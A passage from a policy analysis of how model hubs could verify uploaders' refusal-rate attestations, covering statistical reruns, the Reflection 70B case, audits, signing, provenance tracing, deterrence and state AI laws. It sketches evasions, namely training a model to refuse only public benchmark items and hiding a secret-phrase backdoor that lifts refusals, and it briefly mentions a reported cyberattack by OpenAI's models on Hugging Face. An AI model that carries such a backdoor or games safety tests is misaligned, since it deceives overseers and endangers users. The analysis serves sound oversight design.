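Small exaggerations are harder to catch. If the true rate were 92%, a rerun would typically produce 184 refusals, just under two standard errors below the claim. A tester would need about 480 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A hub that investigated every result more than two standard errors below the claim would also investigate about 2% of honest uploaders.

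Ruling out chance doesn't prove a lie, because the two tests may have differed:

- **Prompts.** A model may refuse a direct request and comply when the same request is part of a story. The uploader may also have added a standing instruction to be careful.
- **Settings.** Most models choose their words partly at random, and the amount of randomness is adjustable. The software may also have run a compressed copy.
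- **Graders.** Some answers begin with a warning and then give half the instructions. One grader counts this as a refusal and another doesn't.

Schnabl and colleagues' results show how much such details can matter. A compressed copy of their Llama model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, or 57.4% when they excluded answers their software couldn't read. The uncompressed model scored 58.9%. They compare this with a published score of 66.7%, from a test that put five worked examples in each prompt. Without anyone lying, the scores varied by 15 points, as much as in the refusal example.

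Anyone who finds a gap should first repeat the test with the uploader's prompts, settings and grader. If the gap remains, the hub can ask the uploader for the model's saved answers. An honest uploader can usually produce them, and they may show that the dispute is about grading.

A matching score can also mislead. In a report by The Decoder, Nvidia researcher Jim Fan explains that developers can easily raise a model's scores by training it on reworded test questions. An uploader could similarly train a model to refuse the requests in a public test such as HarmBench and little else. The model's score would be accurate, and every rerun would confirm it. Testers can catch this only by adding new requests of the same kind.

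### Reflection 70B

In the best-known case of scores that outsiders could not reproduce, Matt Shumer, who ran the startup OthersideAI, released Reflection 70B on September 5, 2024, and called it the world's top open-source model. It was a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis soon found that it did worse than the original Llama model, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

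Within days Shumer replied that something had gone wrong in the upload to Hugging Face and that the published weights were a mixture of several models. He gave a few testers private access to another version. Artificial Analysis got better results from that version but couldn't confirm which model it was testing. New weights later published on Hugging Face did significantly worse than the private version. Users also found signs that Reflection's online service was sometimes passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude.

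A month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an explanation and corrected scores, along with the weights, data and test code. He blamed a bug in the test code and denied using Claude. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives both sets of scores.

| Test | Announced | Corrected |
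|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.9% |

Because the weights were public, outsiders raised doubts within days, but the weights were much less useful for finding out who was to blame. Chaudhary's bug could explain the mathematics scores, but sceptics were not satisfied, and one pointed out that he had had a month to train a new model that fitted his story. If Shumer had signed a statement with the hash of the tested files on the first day, he could have shown that he uploaded the wrong ones, and nobody could have substituted different files later without others noticing.

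Reflection also got this scrutiny because it was supposed to be the best open model in the world. A hobbyist's derivative with 300 downloads would probably get none.

### Spot checks

A hub could audit a random sample of the models that nobody else tests. Suppose it audits 5% of uploads, and an audit detects 90% of lies. The chance of catching any one lie is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. Someone who lies on *n* uploads has a (1 − 0.045)ⁿ chance of never being caught, which is about 40% for 20 uploads.

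| Share of uploads audited | Escapes with 1 lie | Escapes with 5 lies | Escapes with 20 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.5% | 79% | 40% |
| 20% | 82% | 37% | 2% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.001% | Practically zero |

Random audits are therefore a good way to keep companies and prolific hobbyists honest, because they upload often and have a lot to lose. The audits hardly affect somebody who opens an account to publish one dangerous model. He escapes more than 95% of the time, and an audit after publication would come too late to recall the copies. Auditing every capable model before release and a random sample of the rest would make more sense.

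The calculation also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching the liar. If he has found a trick that the hub's test always misses, 20 audits are no better than one. If he spreads his 20 uploads over 20 accounts, he loses only one account when he is caught, unless the hub can link the accounts through an identity check.

### Who pays the tester?

A hub might instead ask uploaders to hire an outside tester, as companies hire accountants to audit their books. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can fail badly if the uploader chooses and pays the tester.

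Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission yearly environmental audits. The factories hired the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that a factory typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one for a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors had presumably not taken all their measurements. The state could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but auditors still filed them.

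Together with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system, in which:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges measured the pollution again, unannounced, for a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
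- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent the same engineers to some of the other factories, without telling the auditors beforehand. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below it. Such false reports were 80% less common under the new system. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest auditors. The factories, especially the dirtiest ones, also cut their pollution.

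Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If the factory chose its auditor, for example, repeat measurements alone would do little, because an auditor could still win business by being lenient.

Most uploaders now test their own models, which is an even clearer conflict of interest than hiring a friendly auditor. A hub could instead copy the whole Gujarat audit scheme. Uploaders of capable models would pay into a fund, an outside body would assign a tester at random, and a second tester would repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating tests would be easier than in Gujarat, where pollution changes from day to day, because a matching hash shows that the model file hasn't changed. But the researchers raised the money for the Gujarat fund themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether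 factories, let alone hobbyists, would pay. The regulator could also close factories, and they probably cleaned up because they feared penalties.

### Signed model files

A digital signature proves that whoever holds a particular private key approved a file, and that nobody has changed the file since. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, now works for models as well. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe the steps:

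1. The uploader's software calculates a hash of the model's files.
2. The uploader logs in through a company such as Google or Microsoft, which confirms that he controls the account.
3. The software creates a temporary pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account. The certificate may last only ten minutes, so the uploader has no long-term key to lose.
4. The software signs the hash with the private key.
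5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but never deletes old ones.
6. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hash and check it against the signature.

On a powerful machine, signing took about 1.5 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 32 minutes for the 405-billion-weight version, whose repository holds 2.3 terabytes. Computing the hash took nearly all of that time.

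Signing has become easier since 2025. That June, an industry group published a common format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signer puts the hashes of all of a model's files into one list and signs the list. NVIDIA uses the format for the models in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's hub Kaggle signed each model automatically during the upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. Automation probably matters a lot, because Hugging Face has long let uploaders sign their changes with their own keys, yet Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 2% of its models used this.

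The same method can cover statements about a model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, proposes signed claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", where P could be a test score. If the claim turns out to be false, people can stop trusting that identity.

A valid signature shows who signed a statement, but not whether the statement is true. It may identify the signer only by an email account. The impostor who copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed his malware correctly as "Open-OSS". A signature also makes a false statement harder to disown, so it could increase the signer's liability. CoSAI therefore goes too far when it suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

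A signature also stops matching when somebody compresses the model, because compression changes the hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this gap between signed models and the compressed versions that people often use. Whoever compresses the model can sign the new version, but that signature can't show that the new version behaves like the original.

### Tracing a derivative to its parent

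A rule based on descent depends on knowing a model's parent, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parentage. The weights still contain good evidence of it. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two independently trained models have unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its parent.

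Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads about 100 to 300 megabytes of samples from a model's files, instead of the full 15 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights. It compares the samples with a database of known base models and gives a probability, or no answer if the evidence is weak. For a merged model, it can also estimate each parent's share, because most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights.

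Somebody who wanted to hide a model's origin could rearrange its weights without changing its answers, which would defeat some simple comparisons. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) designed a score that such rearrangements don't affect. In their tests on small models, including GPT-2, it ranked every fine-tuned, merged, pruned or compressed descendant above every unrelated model. On ten public LLaMA-2 models, it correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated.

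*Witness Overlap* (2026) points out that most such scores show that two models are related but not which came first. Comparing them with a third related model can help establish the order. If B and C are independent fine-tunes of A, the changes from A to B and from A to C have little in common, but the changes from B to A and from B to C overlap because both include undoing B's fine-tuning. The parent is therefore probably the model from which the changes to the other two overlap least.

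The evidence for these methods is weaker for large models and long family trees. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several ancestors at once with a stated level of confidence, but its experiments covered models of at most three billion weights and three generations. Other methods compare only what models write, and *TokenPrint* (2026) cautions that this evidence can't reliably establish exact descent. A hub rarely has to rely on written output alone because it has the weights.

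Even if the methods work perfectly, they leave a gap for distillation, which means training a new model on a capable model's answers. The new model may learn many of the same abilities without inheriting any weights, and Thakur and Khoury's test correctly classes it as not a descendant. A rule based on descent would have to include a question for the uploader about distillation, and a false answer would be hard to disprove from the weights.

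### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Two other techniques let people verify a test result without repeating the test. Researchers developed them mainly for companies that keep their model weights secret, so they are less useful for open models.

Secure hardware is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the auditor and the regulator first agree on the test. The developer then submits the encrypted model, and the auditor submits the encrypted questions. The hardware runs the test and signs a record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) stresses that the signing key must exist only inside the secure hardware, since anyone with a copy could forge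 results.

The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the graphics chip without secure hardware. It was roughly a hundred times slower, so 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes. Schnabl and colleagues ran it on ordinary processors and expect secure graphics chips to cut the extra cost to perhaps five times. Users would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer or the cloud company.

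A zero-knowledge proof replaces this trust with a mathematical check that a calculation produced the stated result. The check doesn't reveal the private numbers in the calculation, which here are the model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that converts the model into a long list of equations, runs the test as usual, and then proves that each answer satisfies the equations for weights with a given hash. The paper demonstrates this only on small models, and a language model needed a separate proof for every token it generated.

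The technique has since improved quickly. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied it to DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, though this still took a lot of computation. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that producing a proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, and that checking it took less than half a second. But they added up separate timings for the main parts of the calculation, using made-up numbers as inputs, and did not time one complete proof for a real model. Their method also measures how likely a model is to produce a given text, whereas a refusal test examines what the model writes when it answers freely.

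Both techniques show at most that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. They can't show that the test was any good, and Liang, Guo and colleagues warn against reading their proofs as a broader guarantee of safety.

When a model's weights are open, a tester can usually run the model instead of relying on these techniques. They would help mainly where something has to stay secret. A developer could prove how a version without safety training had scored while keeping that version unpublished. A government institute could test a model on confidential weapons questions, and secure hardware would let outsiders confirm the score without seeing the questions.

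In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so the developer can't train the model to pass them. Hubs could do the same. An upload already fixes the weights, so the hub would only have to choose the questions afterwards.

### Tests run by the hub

The simplest check may be for the hub to run a short test itself before it publishes a capable model. CoSAI suggests that hubs could independently validate producers' claims and add signed claims of their own. The hub would calculate the hash, send the model a few hundred requests, some of them new, and sign the result. Uploaders would then only have to certify what the hub can't see, such as the training data and the model's purpose. The hub's test would also supply the missing figure for untested derivatives.

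Running the model would take little work compared with choosing good requests, settling disputes over grading and keeping the questions secret. The hub has its own reason to be lenient, so someone outside it should also repeat a sample of its tests.

A determined uploader could still train a model to refuse every harmful request unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, and give the phrase only to his customers. The model would pass the hub's test and any stranger's rerun. He would be safest with a few trusted customers, because the more people he told, the more likely it would be that one of them passed the phrase on to the hub.

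## What does a false attestation cost the person who makes it?

Catching a false attestation deters people only if the signer then loses something. How much the signer loses depends on whether their account is worth keeping and whether anyone can find them.

### When lying pays

A simple way to think about deterrence is to compare what a lie gains with what it costs on average. Lying does not pay when

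*d* × (*A* + *r* × *S*) > *g*

where:

- *d* is the chance that somebody detects the lie;
- *A* is the value of the account the liar would lose, including its followers, reputation and any income;
- *r* is the chance that somebody can then identify him and reach him through a court or regulator;
- *S* is the penalty he would have to pay;
- *g* is what he gains from the lie.

The account's value isn't multiplied by *r* because a hub can close an account without knowing whose it is.

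Suppose a lie is worth $5,000, the chance of detection is 0.2 and the penalty is $100,000. These numbers and the account values in the table are invented.

| Uploader | *A* | *r* | Expected cost of lying | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest account, hard to trace | $1,000 | 0.05 | $1,200 | Yes |
| Modest account, easy to trace | $1,000 | 0.8 | $16,200 | No |
| Throwaway account, hard to trace | $0 | 0.05 | $1,000 | Yes |
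| Throwaway account, impossible to trace | $0 | 0 | $0 | Yes |
| Pseudonym held for years, impossible to trace | $30,000 | 0 | $6,000 | No |

Making the first uploader easy to trace raises the expected cost of his lie more than thirteenfold. A bigger penalty is a poor substitute, because if he stayed hard to trace, it would have to exceed $480,000 to make lying unprofitable.

Somebody who loses a throwaway account loses almost nothing, because he can replace it with a new email address. Even if he had to buy an account that had already passed an identity check, he would lose only about $350, the average price Indra found. But if he has used a pseudonym for years, the hub can punish him without knowing his legal name, because he can't quickly rebuild his followers, his download counts or the trust of other developers. This punishment doesn't work if he is about to give up the pseudonym anyway,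 or has just bought it.

Verifying an uploader's identity doesn't guarantee a high *r*. A scan of his passport may be of little use if he lives in a country whose courts won't cooperate. What he can pay also limits the real penalty. A criminal group that expects to make $1 million from a model would be deterred only if it stood to lose more than $5 million.

The condition also leaves out honest people who are wrongly accused. Suppose a careless hub punished the roughly 2% of honest uploaders whose reruns come out more than two standard errors below their claims. An honest uploader who was certain to be traced would face an expected cost of 0.02 × $101,000, or $2,020, which is twice what the hard-to-trace liar with a throwaway account faces. Without careful investigation, large penalties therefore threaten honest uploaders who give their names more than anonymous liars.

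### Who could impose a penalty?

The hub is the party most likely to act, since it can remove a model, ban an account or withdraw a badge without going to court. One example is GPT-4chan, a 2022 model trained on posts from 4chan. Its uploader, Yannic Kilcher, was easy to identify because he had presented the model in a YouTube video. In it he described using the model to run a chatbot that posted anonymously on 4chan more than 30,000 times. Gorwa and Veale recount that prominent researchers criticised him in public, but the only formal sanction was that Hugging Face blocked access to the model.

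In the formula, *r* was close to 1 but *S* was zero. The hub had no content policy that Kilcher could have broken, and people objected to what the model did, not to a false description of it. Identifying an uploader achieves little if there is no penalty for what he did.

A company that paid for a model because of a false test score could sue the seller for its losses under their contract. Somebody who downloaded the model for free has a weaker case, because Apache 2.0 and similar licences provide the files "as is", without a warranty. An attestation would have to state clearly that this disclaimer doesn't apply to it. The original developer can also withdraw the licence from somebody who breaks its terms, but permissive licences contain few terms.

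Consumer-protection agencies can act against businesses that deceive the public. On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive-practices law, among other grounds, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's office, 2026) names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and concerns ChatGPT, a commercial product whose owner is easy to find. Such laws generally apply to trade or commerce, so they may not cover a hobbyist who gives a model away.

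Prosecutors face a similar limit because fraud usually means obtaining money or property by deception, which fits a company that sells a model on a false safety record better than someone who gives one away. Lying to the US government about something important is a crime even if no money changes hands, but uploaders make their attestations to a hub, not to the government. Prosecutors would have an easier case if the law required uploaders to file their attestations with an agency.

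### The US form for secure software

The US government has already tried compulsory attestations about software. In September 2022, after several serious hacks, the Biden administration told agencies to obtain signed statements from companies that sold them software. MeriTalk reports that the White House approved a standard form in March 2024. Using the form, sellers attested that they followed certain secure development practices taken from a longer list by NIST.

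The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into the government's purchasing rules, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On January 23, 2026, it withdrew the requirement altogether. Vought (2026), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, explained the decision in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calling the processes "unproven and burdensome" and writing that they "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also wrote that they had diverted agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored the threat from insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form.

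The industry disagreed about whether the form was a burden. Lipner, who heads SAFECode, an industry group for software security, wrote that his organisation "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome". Its main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. He added that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. That may be true, but we can infer little from it about the burden on a small company, and even less about the burden on one person who fine-tunes models at home.

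"Unproven" is fair, because there seem to be no published figures on how many sellers signed falsely or whether the software became safer. But the form was in use for less than two years, so its withdrawal isn't evidence that attestations fail. The form also covered how a company worked, which outsiders can hardly check, unlike a test score tied to a published file.

### Contractors who paid for false statements

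US government contractors have paid large sums over false statements about their cybersecurity. Many defence contractors must follow the NIST standard SP 800-171, and for years they assessed their own compliance. A contractor that knowingly misrepresents its security and then bills the government can be liable under the False Claims Act, a law against fraud by contractors.

In principle, the False Claims Act is a strong deterrent. A liable contractor owes three times the government's loss plus penalties, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and typically receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The law firm Mayer Brown's review, *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026), explains that "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a contractor can be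 liable for signing without checking. The government doesn't have to show that anyone broke into the contractor's systems.

The Justice Department's fact sheet *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments* reports nine cybersecurity settlements worth more than $52 million in the 2025 fiscal year. More settlements followed in 2026. ILC, an aerospace company, agreed to pay $13 million (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay more than $2 million (Justice Department, 2026, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M*), and LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, agreed to pay $507,144 (Justice Department, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*).

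| Organisation | Settlement | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|
| ILC | $13 million | Stored sensitive data in the cloud without proper safeguards; lacked required security plans |
| Health Net and its parent | $11.2 million | Falsely certified compliance; ignored auditors' warnings |
| Illumina | $9.8 million | Sold gene-sequencing systems with security flaws and misdescribed the software's compliance |
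| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Reported a wrong security score and was slow to correct it |
| Honeywell Aerospace | $2.04 million | Did not follow SP 800-171 on one network |
| Penn State | $1.25 million | Did not put required controls in place |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | Did not meet cybersecurity requirements; gave an inaccurate security score |
| LOGZONE | $507,144 | Did not put required controls in place on two Navy contracts |

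These are settlements of allegations, and no court found the organisations liable. ILC's parent company, for example, said it had settled without admitting liability.

LOGZONE's case most resembles a false test score on a model hub. The company had given itself a perfect score of 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). When government assessors checked in 2024, they gave it −170, on a scale that goes down to −203. An honest difference in method is unlikely to explain a gap of 280 points, though the settlement doesn't establish who at the company knew the score was wrong.

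After MORSECORP reported its score, a consultant told the company that the score was wrong, and the government alleged that the company did not promptly correct it. An attestation for a model could similarly require uploaders to report mistakes they learn of. Mayer Brown notes that several contractors received credit for disclosing problems themselves or cooperating. A hub could also reduce or waive the penalty for a mistake that the uploader promptly corrects, since otherwise uploaders who found their own mistakes would have a reason to keep quiet.

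Contractors can pay far less than the maximum. The government sought as much as $28 million in the Georgia Tech case, according to Best Lawyers, and settled for about 3% of that. Of Honeywell's payment, $972,628 was restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), so the total was about 2.1 times the restitution rather than three times. In the deterrence condition, *S* should be the amount people actually pay, not the figure in the statute.

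Much of this would not apply to a hub. The Act covers claims for government money, and somebody who uploads a free model isn't asking for any. A company that sold the government an AI system with a false safety statement might be liable, but most uploaders would not be. Contractors are also easy to find, because the government has their addresses and pays them.

A company that lies on an attestation will usually have employees who know, and they may be paid for reporting it. The whistleblower in the ILC case, the company's former director of cybersecurity, will receive $2.35 million, and a former Honeywell employee will receive $375,823, each about 18% of the settlement. An uploader working alone has no colleagues to report him, although his customers might if the reward were large enough.

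Even contractors' signed statements went unchallenged for years. The alleged failures lasted about four years at LOGZONE and Honeywell, and ILC's occurred between 2018 and 2024. Mayer Brown counts fifteen cybersecurity settlements since October 2021, which is few for a government with many thousands of contractors. Either most contractors tell the truth or most false statements go undetected, and we can't tell which from the number of settlements. The Defense Department has since begun requiring outside audits of some contractors instead of relying only on their own assessments.

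### False safety statements under state AI laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, bars developers of frontier AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and may not misrepresent whether they follow it, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen.

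Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers are also forbidden to lie about catastrophic risk, but they face no fine under this section.

Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A similar exemption would suit a hub because it would protect a fine-tuner who ran a standard test correctly and got a misleading result, but not one who made up a number.

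For the companies SB 53 covers, *r* is close to 1 and *S* is the weak point. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that a $1 million fine may be trivial next to these companies' revenues, and notes that injured people can't sue under the law. Even a company just above the revenue threshold takes in more than $1 million a day. Its reputation with customers and investors is probably worth far more than the fine, so *A* may account for most of the cost of a false attestation.

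People disagree about how much checking California's SB 53 provides for. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach that relies on companies to disclose their practices and empowers government bodies to verify what they say. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection seems right about the law as written, and Ziosi also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

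New York and Illinois have passed related laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Illinois added audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, and these partly answer the objection about verification.

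No state appears to have announced a penalty for a false safety statement under these laws. In February 2026, the watchdog Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". A company that writes its own promises can make them hard to enforce by wording them vaguely, and so can an uploader who certifies only that a model was "tested for safety".

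California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late September as part of an investigation into the cyberattack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. The office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), refers more generally to the industry's compliance with California laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The investigation therefore isn't clear evidence that the state is enforcing the ban on false statements.

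None of these laws would do much about the typical uploader, because someone who removes the refusals from another company's model has far less than $500 million in revenue.

### Does signing make people more truthful?

An attestation could work even without penalties if signing made people more honest. For several years, a well-known result suggested that it did, provided people signed before filling in the form. In *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) asked 101 people to report how much they had earned by solving puzzles. Of those who signed a declaration at the top of the form, 37% overstated their results, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. A field experiment in which car-insurance customers reported their mileage seemed to confirm the finding. Some government agencies moved the signature on their forms.

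Six later experiments found no effect of signing first. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports them, and all five researchers who wrote the original paper took part. Five of the experiments tested the idea in somewhat different ways on 4,559 people in total, and the sixth repeated the original puzzle experiment with 1,235. In 2021 outside researchers presented strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the car-insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

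A hub therefore has no reason to expect that putting the signature box at the top will make uploaders more honest. But these experiments mainly compared where on the form people signed, so they don't show that a promise has no effect.

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld et al., 2025) tested promises directly in a much larger experiment. The 21,506 participants, from the UK and US, played a game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. Some made no promise, and the others first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths increased the share of tax people paid by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no statistically significant effect, and experts failed to predict which oaths would work best.

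This is good evidence that some wordings help in a game with small stakes, though even the best oath reduced evasion by less than half. The effect may carry over to a hobbyist who is tempted to tick "tested" without having tested his model, since he too has little to gain and probably thinks of himself as honest, but it is unlikely to extend to somebody who opened the account to deceive.

The wording of a declaration matters, and experts can't reliably guess which version works, so a hub should test several. It could show uploaders different declarations at random, rerun the reported tests on a sample from each group, and compare how often the results fell short of what uploaders reported. The reruns would be the only large expense, and the hub would no longer have to rely on evidence from a tax game.

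### What a false statement costs other people

A false attestation can do more harm than an empty model card because people act on it. A small company might skip its own safety test and put a model into a customer-service product because the uploader certified that the model refused 95% of harmful requests. The harm spreads if later uploaders rely on the statement. Someone who compresses the model might truthfully certify that the parent model has a 95% refusal rate on record, and so pass on the false figure without lying.

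The hub may also check less carefully because it has a signature. Suppose 1,000 capable models arrive, 50 of them dangerous, and the hub can test 200. If it picks them at random, it will test about ten of the dangerous ones. If it tests only models without an attestation, and 800 uploaders sign, including all 50 whose models are dangerous, it will still run 200 tests but miss every dangerous model. The hub catches fewer dangerous models with attestations in this example because liars can sign to avoid the test.

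Vought raised much the same risk when he complained that the software form put compliance ahead of security, though he gave no figures to show that this had happened. A hub can avoid it by choosing which models to test based on their capabilities and treating the attestation as a claim to check. It could also label results to show which ones the uploader reported and which ones someone else has reproduced.

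### Deposits, insurance and sponsors

If penalties can't reach an uploader, the hub could ask him for a **deposit** before he publishes. He would get the money back after, say, 90 days unless somebody proved that his attestation was false. This raises *A* without requiring his name, so it would work even for a new account.

The deposit might have to be large. If the hub detected 20% of lies, the deposit would have to exceed $25,000 to deter somebody with an untraceable throwaway account from telling the $5,000 lie, and few hobbyists could afford that. If the hub tested every capable model and detected 90% of lies, about $5,600 would be enough, and a lie worth only $200 would need a deposit of about $220. Deposits are therefore practical mainly where testing is already good. They would still be unfair to people in poorer countries, and a group expecting to make a million dollars could treat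 the deposit as a business expense.

Somebody also has to decide when an uploader forfeits the money. The hub shouldn't keep it, because it would then profit from finding lies. It could pay whoever proved the attestation false, which would give strangers a reason to rerun tests on obscure models. Payment would also encourage dubious accusations, so the hub would need an appeal process and a clear rule about how far a rerun result must differ from the attested one before the uploader forfeits the money.

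**Insurance** would help victims more than it would deter lying. An uploader would pay a premium, and the insurer would compensate people harmed by a false statement. The insurer would have a reason to test the model before covering it and charge more for a risky one. But insurance would also protect the person who signed. A federal court in Virginia found that an insurer owed a consulting firm its legal costs and part of a $7.6 million False Claims Act settlement, according to Law360's *Consultant's $7.6M Win Bolsters False Claims Act Coverage*. If an insurer paid 80% of the $100,000 penalty in the earlier example, the easily traced uploader's expected cost would fall from $16,200 to $3,400, and lying would again be profitable.

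Insurance policies often exclude deliberate wrongdoing, which would preserve the deterrent against lying but leave the victims of a lie without compensation. Insurers would also have trouble setting premiums, because they have little claims history for published models and it is hard to prove which model contributed to a cyberattack. Insurance seems better suited to companies that make honest mistakes than to anonymous uploaders who lie.

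An organisational **sponsor**, such as a university, company or non-profit, vouches for an uploader and accepts responsibility if his attestation is false. The sponsor has an address and assets, so *r* is high and the penalty can be collected. It also has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to examine the model before vouching for the uploader.

An organisation behind the signer can also end up paying. In one False Claims Act case, the Justice Department announced that Aero Turbine, a defence contractor, and its private-equity owner, Gallant Capital Partners, had together agreed to pay $1.75 million. But Gallant was accused of more than owning the contractor. The government alleged that one of Gallant's employees had directed Aero Turbine to give a software company in Egypt improper access to Air Force information. To make a sponsor responsible for someone else's attestation,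 a hub would have to state that responsibility explicitly in a contract.

Sponsors would probably be cautious, because they would gain little from a stranger's success and could lose a lot if the stranger lied. Researchers with a university post would find a sponsor easily, but self-taught hobbyists might not. Since individuals upload most models, a hub that required a sponsor for every upload of a capable model would exclude many honest people. It could instead offer sponsorship as one option, alongside a deposit or a test by the hub. A sponsor could also know a pseudonymous uploader's identity without publishing it.

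All these remedies work best on people who want to keep publishing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) similarly argues that liability gives commercial actors a reason to behave but doesn't address non-commercial misuse. That is somewhat too pessimistic about hobbyists with long-held pseudonyms, who may care more about their reputation than a company does about a fine. But it is right about someone who wants to publish one dangerous model and disappear. No later penalty is likely to reach that person, so the hub would have to stop them with a test before publication.

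## Who uploads under a pseudonym, and would identity checks drive them away?

Nobody seems to have counted how many people upload models under a pseudonym. The closest figure is the share of downloads that come from personal accounts, which has more than doubled since 2022.

### Downloads from personal accounts

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's logs to study 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. The table shows the share of downloads for each type of account.

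| Type of account | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual user | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
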